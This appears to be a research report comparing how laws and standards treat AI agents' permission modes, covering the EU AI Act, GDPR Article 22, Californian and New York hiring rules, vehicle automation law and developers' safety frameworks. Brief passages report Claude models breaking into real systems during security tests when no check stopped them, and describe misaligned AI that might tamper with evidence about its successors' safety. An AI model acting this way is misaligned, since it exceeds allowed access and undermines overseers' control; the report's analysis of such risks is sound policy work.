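A provider of a high-risk system still has duties after sale. It must collect and review experience from customers' use of the system and correct any problems. The system must be able to log events that help to identify risks and possible substantial modifications. The EU AI Act does not expressly require these logs to show which mode was running, though without that information a provider would struggle to judge whether its oversight measures worked. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which may leave vendors of hiring tools only three months to apply it.

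Monitoring is especially hard if an agent's behaviour drifts, meaning that it changes during use without anyone updating the agent, for instance as the agent accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The legal difficulty is telling when expected adaptation has become a substantial modification.

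Suppose the office assistant remembers recruiters' corrections and gradually begins to favour applicants from certain universities. If the vendor had planned for such learning, Article 43(4) would exempt changes within the documented limits. But a vendor that cannot trace how the assistant has changed cannot show that it is still within those limits. Article 15 also calls for consistent performance throughout a system's life, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance.

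The conclusion applies only to untraceable drift, so an agent with a memory does not necessarily break the Act. A vendor could record what the assistant has stored, reset its memory or switch learning off. It could also have the assistant rank the same test CVs every week and compare the lists. This could reveal a growing preference for certain universities even if no one could explain it. The Act does not expressly require a provider to explain the cause of every change. Nannini and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing for drift that a provider cannot detect, but less so for drift that it can detect and correct without fully understanding it. However, an assistant that accepts almost any request could still drift on tasks the tests do not cover.

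A system can also perform differently because something connected to it has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores each patient's surgical risk and an alarm system uses the scores to decide when to alert staff. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the alarm system may now perform worse because its developers tested it with the old scores. The alarm system's vendor could trace the problem if it knew about the update. Schnurr finds little in the Act about how companies should notify each other of such changes.

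### Rules for the underlying model

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems built on them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with systemic risk. It presumes this risk when training compute exceeds a threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model under Article 51(1)(b), using the criteria in Annex XIII. Under those criteria, a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. "Autonomy" here is closer to capability than to a mode, because the designation covers the model itself. If the office assistant ran on such a model, the model's provider would owe the same duties whether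 customers chose ask mode or unattended mode.

Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, lists autonomous capabilities and use in agents among the factors providers should consider. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The duties may lead a developer to make its model safer for all the products that use it, but they do not specify which mode an employer should use for hiring.

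Adding a mode to a product would not normally make its vendor the provider of the underlying model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that, in the Commission's view, a company becomes the provider of a model by significantly changing its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A new permission menu requires no training, even if it lets the agent work unsupervised for hours.

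### The state of the Commission's guidance

The European Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". It says the AI Office will consider developing strategies for their risks if necessary, and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating their safety and security. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues wrote that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since addressed agents in its final guidelines on transparency, adopted on 20 July. According to Mayer Brown, under these guidelines an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The guidelines do not settle who is responsible when an agent's mode or purpose changes.

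The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain (the companies that develop, supply and use a system). The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the documents planned for 2026. In May the Commission was still preparing the value-chain guidelines, and in June Schnurr described both sets as forthcoming. He recommends that they include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. A new default mode would be a useful example, because the Act's current wording can be read either way.

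## Which laws turn on how much a human decides?

Three laws apply only when software takes over enough of a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. By contrast, the EU AI Act treats a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

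These laws come close to regulating by mode, but they depend on who decides about the applicant, not who approves the agent's actions. In ask mode, a recruiter might approve every file the office assistant opens and then send out its shortlist without reading it. In unattended mode, the assistant might rank the applicants overnight for a manager who reads every CV in the morning, which leaves more of the decision to a human even though the assistant works more autonomously.

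### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about an individual if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person. The GDPR's recitals give recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

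In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a company to escape the ban by adding a human signature, as the word "solely" seems to allow. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

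The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says that any people involved at the banks were following the scores.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say an employee had decided. The bank might also be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. Treating the score as the decision put the legal duties on the company that knew how the score was calculated.

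The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also didn't settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption applied.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 through a Digital Omnibus separate from the one on AI that took effect in July 2026. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, sees this as a move away from the general ban.

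The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, may not accept the change. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft Council compromise appeared to have dropped it. Negotiations were continuing in late May, when the Council's presidency circulated its *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 22 keeps its existing wording unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to amend it.

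### California's definition of human involvement

California approved its regulations on automated decision-making technology in late 2025, according to Littler's *California’s Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how they used it and, in some cases, let people opt out.

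Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making only if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of human involvement, which requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision.

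A tool can strongly influence a decision and still fall outside the regulations, despite the word "substantially". If a trained manager analyses a tool's ranking and then follows it, the decision has had human involvement. An earlier draft by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which could have included this ranking.

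The National Law Review tells businesses that they can avoid the "burdensome compliance activities" if there is enough human involvement. This isn't necessarily evasion, because the regulations encourage businesses to pay a competent person to examine each case.

### New York City's test of weight

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, if the employer uses it to substantially assist or replace discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law doesn't forbid using a tool that does badly in the audit, though other discrimination laws still apply.

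The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines "substantially assist or replace" more narrowly than the words suggest. An employer must do one of three things:

- rely solely on the tool's output;
- give the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a human decision.

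The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposed version defined the tools too narrowly and could weaken the law.

The weight test can also give odd results. Suppose one employer bases half its decision on the assistant's ranking and half on an interview. The ranking doesn't outweigh the interview, so the law doesn't apply unless the employer uses the ranking to overrule another conclusion. A second employer gives the ranking 24% of the weight and four other criteria 19% each. The law applies to the second employer, even though it gives the ranking less than half the weight the first employer does.

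### Few published audits and weak enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied what employers published after Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and asked employers to correct mistakes. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

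These numbers do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool. Others may have decided their tool had too little influence to be covered, or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would also have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

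In practice, the reach of Local Law 144 depends heavily on how employers interpret its scope. Of the 26 employers that responded, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but checking would require knowing how their recruiters weighed each tool's output. Two employers could use the same tool and have different duties because they described their hiring processes differently.

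The published audits may also be unrepresentative. An *impact ratio* compares one group's selection or scoring rate with that of the most favoured group. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with bad results has a reason not to publish them, because they could lead to a discrimination claim.

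In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the DCWP found one compliance problem in 32 companies' published bias audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

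The 32 companies had all published bias audits, so the comparison is weak evidence about employers that had decided the law did not cover them. The DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for such employers. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

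The DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

The law was still in force in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the duties it imposes. Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the DCWP had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The firm advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

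### Two managers and one ranking

Suppose the office assistant ranks 200 applicants and the employer interviews five. One manager reads all 200 files and compares their own judgement with the ranking. Another invites the top five without opening a file. The table assumes each law covers the employer and the job.

| | Manager reads every file | Manager accepts every ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR Article 22** | Probably does not apply, if the manager reaches an independent decision. | Probably applies, because the ranking determines who gets an interview. |
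| **California's regulations** | Do not apply, if the manager understands and analyses the ranking and can depart from it. | Apply, because nobody analyses the ranking. |
| **Local Law 144** | Applies only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules another conclusion. | Applies, because the employer relies solely on the ranking. |

The answer under Article 22 is uncertain because SCHUFA concerned one company's score and another company's decision, whereas here the employer both runs the assistant and chooses whom to interview. A court could find that a manager who always accepts the ranking adds nothing to the automated process, without having to separate the ranking from the employer's decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities supports that finding because it requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

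Reading every file does not guarantee an exemption. If a careful manager prefers one applicant but switches to another because the assistant ranked them higher, New York's rule covers the tool. In California, a manager who reads every CV with care but does not know what the ranking measures would fail the first part of the test for human involvement.

Many managers would fall somewhere in between, for example by reading only the top 20 files. A person then decides about those 20 applicants, while the ranking alone rejects the other 180. A company may call this process "human-reviewed" even though a person reviewed only the final stage. There is a strong argument that Article 22 covers the 180 rejections, because the manager never opened those files, however carefully they chose among the finalists.

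### Nominal review

Laws that base duties on human involvement put those duties where people are most likely to need them. An applicant whom no human has considered has a strong claim to an explanation and a chance to challenge the result. An employer whose managers judge each case already provides some of that protection, so giving it fewer duties rewards it for keeping those managers. The duties also fall on the company that controls the review, since a vendor selling the assistant cannot know which manager will use it.

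The weakness is that an employer can escape the duties by adding a reviewer who reviews very little. The employer's records might look the same whether or not the manager reviewed carefully: the assistant recommended five people, a manager clicked "approve" and the employer invited all five. Rejected applicants know even less. The employer has a financial reason to describe the review as real, and people often approve an AI agent's harmful actions even when their job is to stop them.

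Lawmakers and courts have tried several remedies. California defines what a reviewer must do, which rules out anyone without training or the power to change the result. An employer can show in a job description that a manager has both, but it is much harder to prove that the manager analysed the ranking. California sets no minimum time for each case, so an employer could give a qualified manager ten minutes to review 200 applications.

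SCHUFA points to a different kind of evidence, how often the final decision follows the software. An employer can't change this pattern just by giving someone the title of reviewer. But the rate of agreement alone doesn't show how carefully a manager reviewed the recommendations. A careful manager may agree with a good ranking nearly every time, and a careless one could reject an occasional recommendation for show. A court would also need to know what else the manager looked at.

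Colorado has proposed a presumption that would make it harder for employers to rely on a nominal reviewer. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that it would cover recruiters who consult the software's ranking and choose the highest-placed candidates. One condition is that the final outcome is consistent with the tool's output. Tools used solely to organise or summarise information for human review would be exempt. An employer would also breach its disclosure duties if it could not explain how the AI had materially influenced a decision. The presumption could also apply to a manager who reviews candidates carefully but prefers the same person as the tool. If employers can rebut it, they will have a reason to record why they chose each candidate.

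The remaining option is to allow no exemption for human involvement. California has done this in its civil rights rules on employment, which are separate from its privacy regulations. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the rules cover any computational process that "makes or facilitates human decision-making". They therefore cover both managers' employers, and neither has to prove how much the manager decided. This broad scope is easier to justify because the central duty is not to discriminate, which employers already owe when they hire without software. It would be harder to justify for a yearly independent audit, since an employer with a careful manager would pay as much as one with no real review.

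## How do rules for vehicles and medical devices treat changing modes and functions?

Carmakers and their regulators faced the problem of changing modes before AI developers did. The same car may steer itself on a motorway but need a person to do all the driving in town. The main technical standard therefore grades the feature in use, and a British law also makes legal responsibility depend on which feature is in use. Medical regulators have a related problem with software that does several jobs, only some of them medical.

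### A level for each feature

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels apply to whichever feature is on. Suppose a car has adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front, and a feature that drives by itself in traffic jams. The car might be at level 1 with cruise control on, level 3 with the traffic-jam feature on and level 0 with both off. Automatic emergency braking has no level, because it acts only briefly and does not change who is driving.

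The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most for responsibility. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that at level 3, the system does all the driving in limited conditions, and the driver has to respond only when it prompts them to take over. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

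An SAE level describes the role that the design gives the driver, whether or not the driver performs it. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. This works for classification because an engineer can determine the level from the design. But a level, like the name of an agent's mode, doesn't show that anyone is actually overseeing the system.

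### Operational design domains

A driving feature also has an *operational design domain*, the conditions it is designed to work in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists restrictions a domain can include, such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. An online vocabulary gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

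A defined domain gives engineers something to test. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely in the defined conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then hand control back to a person or put itself in a low-risk state, for instance by stopping. A developer without enough evidence of this may have to narrow the conditions.

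### Authorising features in the UK

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would make these ideas part of British law. The government would authorise a single vehicle or all vehicles of a type, and the authorisation would have to list each self-driving feature, how it turns on and off, and the places and circumstances in which it works. If a car has several features, it must be possible to tell which one is on at any moment.

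The authorisation must also assign each feature one of two modes. In "user-in-charge" mode, someone sits where they could take control. In "no-user-in-charge" mode, nobody needs to sit there, and a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey.

To qualify under the UK Act, a feature must be able to drive safely and legally while nobody monitors the car with a view to stepping in immediately. Unless a company shows that the car is safe without such monitoring, the person in the seat remains the driver in the ordinary sense, however well the feature drives under supervision.

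Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle breaks a traffic law or becomes unsafe in any of its authorised conditions.

### Taking back control

A *transition demand* is a car's request that the user take control within a set period. Where the rules require a car to be able to make these demands, the UK Act calls for requirements that users, including disabled users, can perceive them and have enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another alert when time runs out, and respond safely if the user still does nothing.

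The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties criminal liability for the way the car drives to these stages.

| Stage | Is the person in the seat liable for how the car drives? |
|---|---|
| The feature is off | Yes, as an ordinary driver. |
| The feature is on | No. |
| The car has asked the user to take over, and the period is still running | No. |
| The period has ended and the user has not taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. |
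| The user has tampered with the car to run the feature outside its authorised conditions | Yes. |

The immunity is narrow. It does not cover unpaid tolls, a car that the user leaves parked illegally, or any offence that depends on the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user can still be prosecuted. Anyone who relies on the immunity must generally prove that the feature was on and that the period for taking over had not ended, so the car's own records would be valuable evidence.

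If the government withdraws an authorisation and a user could not reasonably have known, the user keeps the immunity. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents because it could protect a recruiter who relied on a safeguard that the vendor had since removed from the mode.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve automated lane-keeping systems, is more specific about the handover. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself, but it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to do so. The car must check that the driver is belted in and available to take over. It must also record when the system goes on or off and when it requests a handover. The regulation leaves liability to national law, so a country could adopt the ten-second wait and still hold the driver responsible throughout.

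### How much of the UK Act is in force

Most of this scheme does not operate yet. The official text showed that the part on authorising vehicles was not in force on 12 June 2026. Nobody can benefit from the immunity until there are authorised vehicles. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027.

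The government consulted until September on the safety principles it will use to decide whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft principles do not cover handing control back to a user, because the test concerns only whether the car can drive itself. Other rules will have to cover the handover. The department expected a broader UN regulation on automated driving to take effect in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

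Some parts of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act are in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has also covered self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated taxis and buses followed on 15 May.

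London's first robotaxi service did not use those permits. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the city's transport authority had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs. The driver must therefore stay ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. At the time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process for a driverless permit. Wayve's software could one day do the same driving under such a permit with nobody in the seat, and someone other than a driver would then be legally responsible.

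### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, is the best-documented case of a supervised mode going wrong. According to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Tesla described Autopilot as a level 2 system. Drivers therefore had to supervise it constantly.

When NHTSA widened its Autopilot investigation in June 2022 to cover about 830,000 cars, it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. These crashes had injured 15 people and killed one. Fortune (2022) reported that people were using Autopilot in areas where its capabilities were limited, which the car allowed, and that many drivers took no action to avoid a crash despite warnings from the car.

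The agency had analysed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, and Quartz reported that it had singled out 467 of them. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched Autopilot off. Those drivers may have believed the car was still steering, so a switch to less autonomy can also be dangerous if the user does not notice it. Most of the other crashes the agency singled out involved slippery roads.

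NHTSA found that foreseeable misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance feature had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the feature and what it could do. InsideEVs quotes the agency's finding that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a feature that let drivers do so much.

The crash counts are better evidence about driver supervision than about whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, since they do not compare crashes per mile. Tesla's instructions made drivers responsible for watching the road, but the regulator still treated poor supervision as a product defect. Regulators might apply the same reasoning to vendors of AI agents. If users approve about six in seven dangerous commands, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, warning them that they are responsible for what they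 approve does little to make the mode safe.

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and changed their software to encourage drivers to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation to find out whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. In October 2025 the agency began investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, over reports that cars had broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights.

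### Misleading names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in 2022 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it found that the company's marketing had misled buyers. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but said in February 2026 that it would not, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

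The UK restricts certain marketing terms in advance. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) reports that from 7 January 2027, companies may not use eight terms, including "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving", to promote vehicles that lack official recognition as self-driving. Companies can still describe a single feature accurately, as in "autonomous emergency braking". "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself.

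Such a list would be harder to write for AI agents. The UK can reserve "self-driving" for cars that pass an official test, but there is no official test for calling an agent "Auto". A regulator could still apply the more general rule and act against a vendor whose label leads customers to expect checks that the mode does not perform.

### Medical products with several functions

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A product can therefore have some functions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and others that it does not. *Multiple Function Device Products* (Lenz, 2018) quotes the agency's draft definition of a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". A function can be the whole intended use or only part of it.

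The 21st Century Cures Act forbids the FDA to regulate non-medical software functions directly (Ropes & Gray, 2020). Under its final policy, *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), the FDA reviews a product's medical function together with any effect that the other functions have on it. The policy is guidance and does not bind companies.

If an app examined photographs of moles for signs of cancer and also booked appointments, the FDA would not review how well it booked appointments. But the agency could consider whether the booking function might slow the analysis or attach a photograph to the wrong patient's record. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA encourages companies to separate such functions where possible, because this helps control risks, including cybersecurity risks. A company can also ask the agency to consider how another function benefits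 the medical one.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would probably treat a general office assistant as high-risk as a whole. Under an FDA-style rule, reviewers would instead start with the ranking function and look for anything else that affects it. Reformatting CVs would matter if the assistant ranked the reformatted versions, because a dropped line could lose an applicant an interview. Tidying the sales department's spreadsheets would matter only if it shared something with the ranking function, such as a memory that carried information between the two jobs.

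This would spare vendors from testing harmless functions as strictly as risky ones, but it works only if the vendor knows how the functions interact. Engineers can give two functions in ordinary software separate code and data, but an AI agent uses one model for both. An update meant to improve the agent's spreadsheets could therefore also change how it ranks people. The regulator would have to make the vendor repeat the ranking tests after such an update, even if the vendor had not touched the ranking function.

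### Liability by level of autonomy

In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2024), Smakman, Soder and colleagues proposed using the vehicle approach to organise liability for harm caused by AI agents. They would place agents on an autonomy scale and analyse how tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another, applies at different points on the scale. They use the UK Act to show how such a scale could work in practice. Another version of the proposal, *Levels of Autonomy*, calls the scale preliminary.

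If a court applied the UK model to the office assistant, the employer would be responsible for a rejection email that its recruiter had approved in ask mode. The vendor would be responsible for one sent in unattended mode, provided the employer had stayed within the vendor's conditions. If the assistant asked the recruiter to check a name and the recruiter ignored the request until the deadline passed, responsibility would return to the employer. Under these rules, the vendor would have a strong reason to offer unattended mode only for work that the assistant does reliably.

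The vendor would also have a reason to add approval prompts, because each one would shift liability to a recruiter who is likely to approve the action anyway. One possible remedy, suggested by the Autopilot recall, is to keep the vendor partly liable in supervised modes unless it can show, with tests on real users, that people notice the mistakes they are supposed to catch.

The UK immunity is also an imperfect model for compensation, because it concerns criminal offences. In Britain, compensation for accidents caused by self-driving cars comes mainly from compulsory insurance under a 2018 Act. An injured pedestrian can usually recover money from an insurer whichever mode the car was in, and the insurer can then pursue the carmaker. Companies that use AI agents have no equivalent duty to insure. An applicant harmed by an agent might therefore have to prove which mode it was running in, using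 logs that only the employer or vendor holds.

### How far the comparison holds

A driving feature always has much the same task, which is to move a car along a road without hitting anything or breaking the law. The UK government can therefore test a motorway feature against the conduct of a careful and competent driver. An office agent's task changes with each request, for example from reformatting CVs to ranking applicants, so no single standard of conduct covers all its work.

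Operating conditions are also easier to measure for a car on a road than for an AI agent. A car can detect rain, read its speed and compare its position with a map. An agent can detect some conditions just as reliably, such as which folder it is working in, whether it has internet access and whether an email address belongs to the company. A vendor could use these conditions to define a domain. For example, unattended mode might work only on copies of files, with no way to send anything outside the organisation. The software would have to keep checking the conditions and stop when they no longer held. In the security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems, the testers assumed that there was no internet connection, and nothing stopped the models when that proved false.

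Such a domain would prevent many accidents during unattended use, but it would not stop the assistant from doing high-risk work. For example, a recruiter could have it rank applicants entirely within a folder of copies. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but the assistant has no equivalent for detecting that a request amounts to ranking, and an AI model that classified requests would make mistakes.

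A general agent that accepts any request is more like a level 5 car than a feature that drives only on motorways. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes the operational design domain at level 5 as unlimited, meaning that the car can operate everywhere. A carmaker that claimed this would need evidence from every kind of road and weather. Vendors of general agents offer unattended modes for almost any office task without comparable evidence, partly because nobody has a list of the tasks to test.

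Agents are easier to regulate than cars in one respect, because they can usually wait for a person. The office assistant can pause overnight before sending an email, but a car at speed cannot wait for its driver, so handover rules for cars have to set time limits in seconds. Pausing an agent is less safe halfway through a job. If the assistant stops after sending 60 of 200 rejections, the recruiter has to work out who has received one and whether the remaining names are right. That may mean reading hours of the agent's work, whereas a driver taking over can look at the road. Rules for agents could therefore allow much more time for a handover than rules for cars do, and require the agent to give the person a usable account of what it has done and what remains.

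## Which unit do AI developers use in their own safety policies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly assess the model, based on what it could do in the most capable setup that they or an attacker could build. Each company also has some rules that depend on how people use the model, and most of these cover work inside the company. None of the three policies lists a change of permission mode as a reason for a new assessment, though OpenAI's wording could cover one.

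The policies are about extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar list and adds large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risks" and leaves other harms to the company's other rules. An office assistant that ranked job applicants unfairly, or deleted a company's personnel files, would fall far below these thresholds. A developer could therefore follow its policy fully without testing for harms like these.

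All three companies revise these documents often. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. Google DeepMind's dates from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets Californian and EU law, and described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

### What the developers assess

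Google DeepMind builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels". Each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions. The company treats different versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. By that definition, an agent is the same model in ask mode and in unattended mode.

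OpenAI's framework applies to deployments, meaning releases or uses of a model, that might plausibly reach a danger threshold OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. These include new frontier models, as well as agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, even those that only OpenAI's staff use. An agentic system is a model together with its tools, so this unit is closer to the product.

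The main table in Anthropic's safety policy has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". Usage matters most in the threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. That threshold covers systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive. Anthropic could cross it without training a new model, by relying more on an existing one and giving it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

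Google DeepMind also has a threshold based on use. A model reaches the first level for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. The company expects such acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows rather than from one model. The next level is based on capability, and a model reaches it if it could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at roughly the same cost.

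It makes sense that thresholds based on use appear mainly in rules for AI research. A developer cannot watch everything that millions of customers attempt, so for weapons it has to ask what the most determined of them could achieve. Google DeepMind expects some outsiders to put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own testers do, but it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore learn a lot about the risk there from its own progress.

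### What prompts a new assessment

Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, although it may skip the tests for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. After training the model further, the company checks whether it has become materially more capable. It repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

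Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

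The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy relied more on measurements of the model. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months' worth of post-training improvements. Neither the old triggers nor the new ones include giving customers a more autonomous mode.

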